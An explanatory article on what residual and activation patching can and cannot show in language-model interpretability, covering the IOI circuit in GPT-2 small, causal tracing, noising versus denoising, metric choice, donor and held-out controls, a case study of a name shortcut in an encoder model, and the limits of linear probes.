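# What residual patching can and cannot show about circuits, modules and features in language models

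## What is residual patching, and what is claimed from it?

Residual patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. The experimenter runs a language model on two closely matched prompts, copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and measures any change in the output. If the output changes, the copied state affects it at that point in the network, on those prompts. Residual patching is a type of activation patching, in which the experimenter may copy any internal value, such as the output of a single neuron.

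Researchers use patching to find where in a network a piece of information is located and which parts act on it. Many papers also conclude from patching that they have found the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, a part that the model reuses elsewhere, or the units in which it represents the world. These conclusions need more evidence than patching provides.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

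The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, and brings in a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

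Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The running vector h is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. At layer ℓ, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have added at that position so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

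*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes this stream as a natural target for patching because layers pass information to one another through it. But patching it at one position replaces everything the earlier layers wrote there, so the result does not show which component wrote the part that mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend starting with residual patches before moving to finer patches on heads, neurons or the connections between them.

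### A patching experiment, step by step

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible completion is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" produces a corrupted prompt that still lines up with the original token by token, but the sensible completion is now "John".

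The output measure is usually the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The experiment then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save the residual stream at every layer and position, and record the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
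3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer replace the residual stream over a chosen span of tokens with the saved clean values. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the logit difference once more.

The span might be a single token, such as the second name, or all the tokens of a phrase. The patch effect is the change from the second run to the third. Researchers often express it as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which makes results easier to compare:

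restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the metric is 3.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 2.0 on the patched run. The patch effect is 3.0, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4.0, and restoration is the ratio of the two, 0.75. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference this way, so 1 means full recovery and 0 means no improvement over the corrupted run. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same ratio to the probability of the right answer and multiplies it by 100.

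Barez and colleagues point out that restoration can rise above 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same output. Using the logit difference can also mislead. If the clean run gives a difference of 3.0 and the corrupted run −3.0, a patch that merely destroys the model's preference between the two names will bring the difference to 0 and score a restoration of 0.5. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the logits separately.

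A full study repeats the third run for many layers and spans. In GPT-2 small, on an IOI pair like the one above, the effect is at the second name in the early layers and moves to the last token of the prompt around layers 7 and 8. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a similar sweep on a different task, using 160 items with the names swapped in the corrupted input. Copying the clean state of the name tokens gave a restoration of 0.93 at layer 12, 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. Description tokens restored almost nothing on their own at any layer, but patching markers, names and descriptions together restored at least 0.86 at every layer. So by layer 24 the difference between the runs was no longer at the name tokens and had most likely moved to the markers.

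### Denoising, noising and ablation

Copying clean values into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether the patched state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies corrupted values into the clean run and sees whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the patched state is necessary to maintain it.

Denoising and noising can give different results for the same components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its corrupted value, but noising A alone breaks it. If the third needs only one of them, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising either has no effect, because the other still works. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction can therefore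 miss both A and B.

Their other example is a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer without a patch to the head, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising with a late residual patch can bypass even more components, because the patch includes what all earlier layers contributed at its position.

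Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets its output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average value. They instead used the component's mean output over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The mean still carries the information that a name stands at a given position, but not which name appears twice. An experimenter can also replace the component's output with its output on another input. If that input is the corrupted prompt, this is the same as noising.

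Zero ablation disturbs everything a component contributes, while a patch disturbs only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, whereas patching from an Italian translation traces how it handles the language and may leave the components that recall facts unaffected. In the IOI pair, both prompts are in English and both call for a name next, so patching will not reveal the components that handle the language or the need for a name, even if the model depends on them.

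### The heads in the IOI task

Wang and colleagues built their IOI sentences from 15 templates. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. To find out how the model did this, they worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that passes one head's changed output only to a chosen target, such as the logits or another head.

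They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Five kinds of head matter most for what follows.

| Head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and writes a signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| S-Inhibition | Last token | Attends to the second "John" and steers the Name Movers away from "John" ("S" stands for subject) |
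| Name Mover | Last token | Attends mostly to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | Last token | Attends to names as a Name Mover does, but lowers their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | Last token | Takes over the copying when the Name Movers are ablated |

The remaining heads, called Previous Token and Induction heads, supply a second route for detecting the repeated name.

Not all the evidence for these roles comes from patching. The three Name Movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through the part of each head that determines what it writes, the name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They found the Backup Name Movers by accident, when they ablated all the Name Movers at once to check that they had missed none and the logit difference dropped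 by only 5%. They then identified the eight heads with the most direct influence after the ablation. Only four of these had closely resembled Name Movers beforehand.

### From mediation to causal tracing

Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin is then an intermediate variable, because it also affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

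They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. They measured the indirect effect through one component by patching it, in the sense used here. They left "nurse" in the prompt, set that component to the value it takes when the word is "man", and recorded how much the ratio changed.

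Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to the residual stream and called it causal tracing. They took factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and then restored the clean state at one token and layer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points, a little under half.

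From this and some further tracing, they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that attention then copies the result to the last token. They wrote that "we propose that this picture is complete", meaning that it made no further difference which of the middle layers held a given fact. This claim about how a model stores knowledge goes well beyond reporting a patch effect. They also tested it by rewriting the weights of a single MLP block to insert new facts.

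The tracing result depended on the kind of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for another one instead of adding noise, the sharp peak in the middle MLP layers largely went away. On these factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak two to five times higher than swapping did, however many adjacent layers they restored at once. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the more concentrated effect. They suspected that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally enter, and they recommended swapping tokens, though they did not call the original finding an illusion.

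### Five claims of different size

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims" and "rigorous causal proof". This causal language is reasonable for the effect of the edit itself, since the experimenter made the change and observed the result. It becomes a problem when it is also applied to things that nobody edited.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers seldom state the assumptions on which their causal claims depend. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on these assumptions, though six partly discussed them. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would be unlikely to appear. Lin and Liu chose both sets by hand, so the counts illustrate the omission but don't measure how common it is.

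The five claims below are distinct and are ordered from the weakest to the strongest. The example sentences are invented, but a paper might contain any of them.

| Claim | How a paper might put it |
|---|---|
| An effect at one span | "Patching the second name at layer 6 restores 75% of the logit difference on our 200 prompt pairs." |
| A complete circuit | "These 26 heads are the mechanism by which GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects." |
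| A reusable module | "The S-Inhibition heads are a general device for suppressing repeated items, which the model also uses in other tasks." |
| A feature dictionary | "The 16,000 directions we learned at layer 8 are the units in which the model represents its input." |
| Prevalence | "Language models identify indirect objects by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it." |

An effect at one span is the result of an edit that someone has actually made, and it holds for the layer, span, prompt pairs and output measure used. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the reported number as an average over a population of intervention tests, so the number may change if the population does.

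*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "circuit" in a modest sense, for a sparse subset of the model that recovers much of the model's performance on a task under a stated procedure. Calling a circuit complete adds the claim that the model uses nothing outside it for the task, not even as a backup. A single patch cannot establish this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect transfers to new examples. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) note in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that circuit explanations often combine effects measured one component at a time, which assumes that each effect stays the same when the other components change.

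Calling a set of components a module implies that it does the same job across inputs and tasks, and that one could change it without disrupting other jobs. Experiments on IOI sentences alone cannot show whether this is true, because a head that suppresses a repeated name in those sentences may do something different in a computer program or a list.

A feature dictionary is a proposed list of the units a model uses to represent information. The proposed units usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), researchers commonly interpret these directions as features the model uses in its computation. The dictionary is meant to describe every state that can arise at that point in the network, whereas a patching experiment concerns the difference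 between two prompts.

Prevalence is the share of a defined population of prompts or models in which a mechanism operates. It comes last in the list because the unrestricted claim in the table reaches furthest, covering prompts and models that nobody has run. This placement is a little arbitrary, since one could make a modest prevalence claim about a single span effect in a handful of models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the same family. They again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the output, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

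## What does a successful patch at one span show?

A successful residual patch supports the claim that, for the tested prompt pairs, copying the state at the chosen layer and span into the corrupted run is enough to move the output measure by the observed amount. This claim applies only when the rest of the corrupted run is left as it was, and the effect may change if other components do. The patch does not show which components wrote the copied state, which later components read it, or how the state encodes the information.

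In the IOI sweep in GPT-2 small, patching tracks where the information about the second name goes, but not what the model computes from it. The effect moves from the second name to the last token around layers 7 and 8, and Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that at least two algorithms would produce this. In the one that Wang and colleagues found, heads at the second "John" detect that the name is a repeat, and the S-Inhibition heads pass that signal to the last token. But the heads in layers 7 and 8 could instead copy the name "John" to the last token, and later heads could then copy every earlier name except that one.

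How the copied state encodes the answer is just as uncertain. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John", but it also moves the right answer from first to second position in the opening clause. The state might therefore encode a name or a position. One could separate the two by taking the state from a prompt that begins "When John and Mary", where "Mary" is still the right answer but comes second.

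### Automatic restoration

Patching in the clean residual stream at every position of a layer gives a restoration of exactly 1, whatever the model has learned. After that layer, a transformer computes its output only from those residual streams and its fixed weights, so all later computation is the same as in the clean run.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this layer by layer in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They also tested it on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters by copying the whole residual stream between runs on unrelated tasks. Whichever layer's stream they copied, the patched output distribution exactly matched that of the run it was copied from. They wanted to save memory when running models, but their result also means that a patch covering all positions cannot distinguish one layer from another.

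A report of a patch therefore has to name the span. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared layers in three small models by how much a patch shifted the response towards good or bad news. The effect of bad news peaked at 14–27% of the model's depth and that of good news at 53–66%. But the paper's patching procedure specifies only the layer, not the token positions. If the patch covered every position, all layers should have had the same effect and the peaks would mean little. If it covered only the last token, the peaks could reflect the layers at which the information reaches it.

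Copying the last position after the last layer is also bound to succeed, because only the final rescaling and the conversion to logits remain. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a restoration of 1.000 with no variation for this patch in Mamba-130M, a non-transformer model with a residual stream. The paper uses this result only to check that the code works, and uses the result from the previous layer as evidence.

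In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer but banned the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. At each layer, Rana took the state at the position where the answer begins from a run without the ban, copied it into the run with the ban, and measured the change in the banned word's probability. Where the model had obeyed the ban, the probability rose by 0.38 at layer 27. That is the model's last layer, where the patch necessarily reproduces the output of the run without the ban, so 0.38 is the average gap between the two runs. The earlier layers are more informative. The change was under 0.01 through layer 17, no more than 0.07 through layer 25, and 0.24 at layer 26, so most of the ban's effect arrived at this position in the last two layers.

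Some null results are automatic as well. Attention in GPT-2 never brings in information from later positions, so every state before the first changed token is identical in the two runs, and copying it does nothing. At the input to the first layer, the two runs differ only at the changed token, so copying its state restores everything.

The IOI sweep therefore had to start with full restoration at the second name and end with full restoration at the last token. In between, the information moved fairly sharply at layers 7 and 8 and did not stop at any token on the way, neither of which the architecture required. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same general shift, from the subject to the final token, in sentences that test whether a model can link an active sentence to its passive form. In each case the evidence comes from comparing spans and layers,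 because high restoration at a single span may be automatic.

### The Laya study

*Deneb-Vritra*, the source of the name-token sweep in the previous section, combines residual patching with several other interventions on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among listed options and generates no text. Laya is an encoder, so each position can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The input contains a text, a question about it, and a short name and one-sentence description for each option. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score at that token.

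The researchers at Intel tested whether Laya follows the names or the descriptions when they conflict. They moved each name to the next option's description and changed nothing else, so the right answer was still the option with the right description. On 951 synthetic questions, v1, their fine-tuned version of Laya, chose that option 33.1% of the time. It chose the option that now had the right name 58.8% of the time, a choice they call the name shortcut. On the 320 questions they used for interventions, v1 took the shortcut 66.9% of the time.

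For the patches, the clean run had the original names and the corrupted run had the swapped ones. The measure was how far the option with the right description outscored its best competitor. The researchers used two sets of questions, on departments and topics, to select the model parts they would test, and held out two others, on hardware failures and sentiment. These are the restorations at some of the 28 layers, counted from zero:

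| Copied tokens | Questions | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | Selection | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Markers | Held-out | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | Held-out | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Copying the description, question or text tokens restored at most 0.05 at any layer.

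The setup almost guarantees the results at both ends of the table. The names are the only words that differ between the two inputs, so copying their clean states in early layers should repair most of the damage. The model's scores are computed from the marker states, so copying those in late layers should also repair it. (Two small layers follow the encoder, but skipping them lowered v1's accuracy only from 90.3% to 89.4%.) The informative results are the jump in the marker row between layers 15 and 16 and the lack of any effect at the other spans. Copying the clean states of the description tokens did not help, even though they are right next to the names.

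The scores restored by patching different spans can add up to more than 1, so they can't be read as shares of responsibility. On the selection questions at layer 16, patching the markers restored 0.90 and patching the names restored 0.56, for a total of 1.46. A likely explanation is that clean marker states replace what the markers have already read, while clean name states stop later layers from reading the wrong names, so either patch alone recovers much of the score.

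The patch also doesn't show what the marker states contain. In the clean run, the correct option has the right name and the right description. Its marker state might encode the name, that the name matches the text, or that the option is correct.

#### From the span to the route

To find out how the names reach the markers, the researchers blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 cut the shortcut rate from 66.9% to 16.2% overall and from 75.0% to 19.4% on the held-out questions. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed, at 90.0% against 90.3%. Blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions in the same layers raised the held-out shortcut rate to 90.6%. Blocking any of six other kinds of connection changed the overall rate by no more than 5.9 points in any four-layer window.

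Unlike the patch alone, this supports the claim that the markers read the names directly in these layers and that the shortcut depends on it. But the same connections can be useful. When the descriptions were deleted, leaving the names as the only guide to the options, blocking these connections lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%.

The search for the responsible heads was much less successful. Replacing the output of each of the 448 heads in turn with its mean changed the shortcut rate by at most 8.8 points, and two heads tied for this largest effect. One, in layer 16, gave 71.8% of its attention at the markers to the option's own name, while the other, in layer 15, gave it almost none. Across all heads, a head's attention to the name was essentially uncorrelated with the effect of replacing its output (correlation 0.01).

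Ablating the ten highest-ranked heads together lowered the held-out shortcut only from 75.0% to 66.9%. Ablating the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but also reduced accuracy with the original names to 41.9%. Ablating 80 random heads left that accuracy at 85.2%, so the top 80 clearly do other work that the model needs.

#### Probes, other checkpoints and failed predictions

The researchers also trained linear probes on the marker states. The probes could identify an option's name with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0, yet copying the marker states restored almost nothing before layer 13. A probe can therefore decode a property from a state before the model uses it there. From layer 16, where the patches began to work, a probe for which option had the right name did clearly better than one for which option had the right description.

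They then tried to remove the direction that the name probe had found. The shortcut rate did not change, but the edit moved the score gap between the two competing options by only 0.11 points on average. Removing a random direction moved it by 0.20 points, and the gap had a standard deviation of 18.0 across questions. An edit this weak cannot show whether the model uses the probe's direction, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

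In all five versions of the model that the researchers tested, clean marker states restored half the margin somewhere between layers 13 and 17. One version, which had been fine-tuned on data with randomised names, had a shortcut rate of only 11.2%. When the researchers blocked its markers from reading the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9%. This version evidently still read the names but normally gave more weight to the descriptions.

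The fine-tuning data for v1 included all four kinds of question, so the two "held-out" kinds were held out only from the choice of layers and heads. The researchers also fine-tuned a version without those two kinds. Blocking the name connections in this version cut its shortcut rate from 64.4% to 17.5% on the full sample, so the result does not depend on fine-tuning with the held-out kinds.

Before the experiments, the researchers wrote down 12 numerical predictions, though no third party recorded the date. Nine failed. They expected the markers to read the names in layers 0 to 7, but blocking the connections there changed the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. They also expected the ten most important heads to account for at least half of the summed effect, but those heads accounted for 29%. One of the three successful predictions was that patching would show marker states becoming sufficient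 between layers 10 and 16. So the researchers were right about the span, but wrong about how the information got there and how many heads were involved.

The study shows that in v1, copying the clean marker states at layer 16 restores 0.90 of the lost margin on 160 selection questions and 0.70 on 160 held-out ones. Together with the attention experiments, this result also supports a claim about which positions the markers read, and in which layers. The experiments don't show that some set of heads is the circuit for the name shortcut, and *Deneb-Vritra* expressly makes no claim of a sparse or complete circuit. All the questions are synthetic, and all five models are versions of Laya, so the result may not carry over to longer texts or other architectures.

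### How the set-up changes the result

#### The corrupted prompt

A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. In multiple-choice questions, for example, an experimenter can change which letter is correct or which content is correct, and a span that matters for the letter may not matter for the content. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses both changes, on the grounds that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

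Even within one task, the choice of tokens to corrupt affects which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the second "John" in IOI prompts and patched single heads. This missed most of the three Name Mover heads, even though these heads write the answer. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They think the first corruption traces which name is the answer, or its position, while the second traces the names themselves.

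They also looked at why adding random noise gives different results from swapping tokens. After a swap, the Name Movers behaved normally, except that they attended mostly to the other name. After noise, they divided their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Patching the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers, gave a restoration of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Noise had apparently disturbed more than the information under study, so the same patch left more unrepaired.

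These experiments patched heads rather than residual spans, but the problem applies to spans too. Low restoration can mean that the span lacks the relevant information, or that the corruption has damaged something else the model needs to use that information.

#### The measure

Probabilities can exaggerate some effects and hide others. A gain of 2 in one logit, with the others fixed, raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 0.1% only to 0.7%. In a sweep, this can make a steady build-up look like a sudden jump at one layer. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same warning about measures that only record whether the answer is right, because only the patch that happens to change the answer shows an effect.

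Zhang and Nanda found that measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After a token swap, GPT-2 small gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a negative effect was about −0.027, and one of the two Negative Name Movers went undetected because it scored −0.022. They detected both using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

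In factual recall, how much a token seemed to matter depended on the measure. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL after a token swap and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A paper that used only probability could therefore make the last token look much more important than it does by logit difference.

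A fixed bias toward one answer can also distort the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, such a bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the usual difference of 3. Nanda suggests using each prompt in a pair once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so that the bias cancels out.

#### Direction and averaging

The Laya patches were all denoising, so they test whether the clean states are sufficient, not whether the model needs them. When two spans hold the same information, a paper that reports only denoising might call each essential, and one that reports only noising might conclude that neither matters.

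An average over prompts can also hide opposite effects. In Rana's experiment, copying the state from the run without the ban raised the banned word's probability on prompts where the model had obeyed, but lowered it by up to 0.15 on prompts where the model had used the word anyway. In those failures, the ban seems to have made the word more likely. Rana reported the two groups separately. A single average would have shown a smaller effect, or none at some layers.

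### Controls for a span claim

#### Unrelated donors

The donor is the run that supplies the copied state. One control is to use a donor that lacks the information in question and check whether the patch still works.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found passages that a 34-layer Gemma model translated well in one language direction but badly in another. They copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one and scored the result by its overlap with a reference translation. In one set of 980 cases, the good run was into English and the bad run into another language. The patch raised the overlap with the English reference by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16.

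The patch at layer 16 supplied a signal to write in English. Its success doesn't show that the state there contains the content of the translation, because a donor state from a different passage gave the same 28.5 points as the matching one. The two donors' results first differed at layer 17, where the matching donor gave 36.1 points and the other gave 31.8.

When both runs had the same target language, so no language switch was possible, the matching donor raised the score by 1.79 points at layer 17 and the unrelated one lowered it by 2.35. The matching donor also did better on multiple-choice reading questions, where patching at layer 17 brought accuracy to 0.71, while accuracy with the unrelated donor stayed near chance (0.25).

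How much a donor control rules out depends on how similar the control donor is to the original one. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how models prepare a rhyme, a patch from a prompt with a different rhyme word led Gemma-3-27B to use the new rhyme in up to 96% of cases, and Qwen3-32B in up to 90%. Patching in a state from a sentence about the weather, or a vector of zeros, had almost no effect, so general disruption is not enough to produce the new rhyme. But the weather sentence differs from the rhyming prompt in almost every respect, so this control cannot show whether the effect comes from the rhyme word or from other features of the prompt.

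Patching from a donor with the same task but different content is a stricter test. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule but contain different tokens. If the patch still works, the copied state must hold something that does not depend on those tokens. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports that patches at three positions restored the behaviour almost fully, or more than fully, when the donor was the same item, but that restoration was negative on average when the donors were different items.

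#### Other spans and other prompts

The experimenter should also patch spans that are not expected to matter, as the Laya study did with the question and the text. These results are most useful for spans whose states differ between the two runs, because patching identical states has no effect.

A similar check applies the same patch to prompts where it should do nothing. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copies a state from a prompt that spells out a constraint into prompts where the constraint applies and into prompts without it. The patch counts as specific only if it shifts the gap in natural log probability between the right answer and the tempting wrong one by more than 1.0 in the first group and by no more than 1.0 in the second. The thresholds were fixed in advance, so they could not be chosen to suit the result.

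#### Held-out prompts

A sweep over 28 layers and six spans gives 168 results, and the best of them will probably overstate the true effect because it was selected partly by chance. Choosing the layer and span on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another corrects for this. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* repeats this procedure over 200 splits of its data.

Random splits of similar prompts guard against chance results, but not against results that depend on one template or topic. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends testing on whole families of new prompts. In the Laya study, for example, the markers at layer 16 restored 0.90 on the selection questions but 0.70 on the held-out kinds of question.

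#### Token alignment

Patching a span requires the same number of tokens in both runs, in corresponding positions. If "Mary" is one token and its replacement is two, every later token shifts by one, and patching by position may replace one word's state with that of a different word.

Researchers often discard prompts whose tokens do not line up. For its patching experiments on drug names, *What's in a Name?* (2026) keeps only the 168 sets in which the real and invented names have equal token lengths, the full prompts do too, and changing the name makes a measurable difference. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves out two types of corruption, dropped words and added distractors, because they change the length of the prompt. In the Laya study, 86% of the name spans lined up, and the researchers patched only those. The results apply to the prompts that remain, and names that split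 into unusual numbers of tokens may well be the rarer ones.

Another solution is to patch a token that has the same role in every prompt. Qian and Scherrer used the final colon of their template, so the passages before it could have any length. But this tests only one position and doesn't show where the information was before it got there.

Finally, copying a run's own state back into itself should change nothing. The Laya researchers checked this and found a difference of exactly zero. Rana added such a check after discovering that, in the first version of the paper, earlier patches had altered a saved state that later patches reused. Rana reran all the experiments with corrected code.

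## What does a probe add to a patch?

A residual patch copies a whole state, so a successful patch does not show what the state encodes. Researchers often use probes to investigate this. A probe can show that a property, such as which name occurs twice, can be recovered from the state, but not that the model uses that property.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, the experimenter runs the model on many labelled prompts and saves the state at one layer and position for each. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the state, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

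p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the saved state, A is a learned matrix with one row per label, b is a learned vector of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probe measures how far the state extends along a single direction and compares the result with a threshold.

The usual score for a probe is its accuracy on examples held out from training, compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Some papers instead use AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

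A high probe score means that the probe found a linear rule that separates the labels, but the model's later layers may apply a different rule or none. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Probes for the target property had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the earliest point onwards. The AUROC of the largest model's own answer scores, however, started at 0.524, barely above chance, and passed 0.9 only at the end of training.

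Xun also pushed the states along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this changed the answers no more than a push in a random direction, and stronger pushes did not help. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse. This tests only one simple kind of edit at one place, but it is the first edit to try if one expects a direction that is good for reading a property to be good for controlling it too.

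### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this, still in use, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity.

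A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control. Its success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any labelling of the words. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

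Control accuracy depends on the model's states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the same probes used states from a random model.

Recent studies adapt the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from states along a model's written reasoning. A probe could do this by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate there. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but makes the individual labels random. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

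### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the state should damage the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test BERT, a 2018 Google model. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until no probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited states to BERT's last step and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

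| Erased property | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified where phrases started far more accurately than the 59.3% expected from guessing, but BERT's last step did not depend on this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the damage caused by erasing the property.

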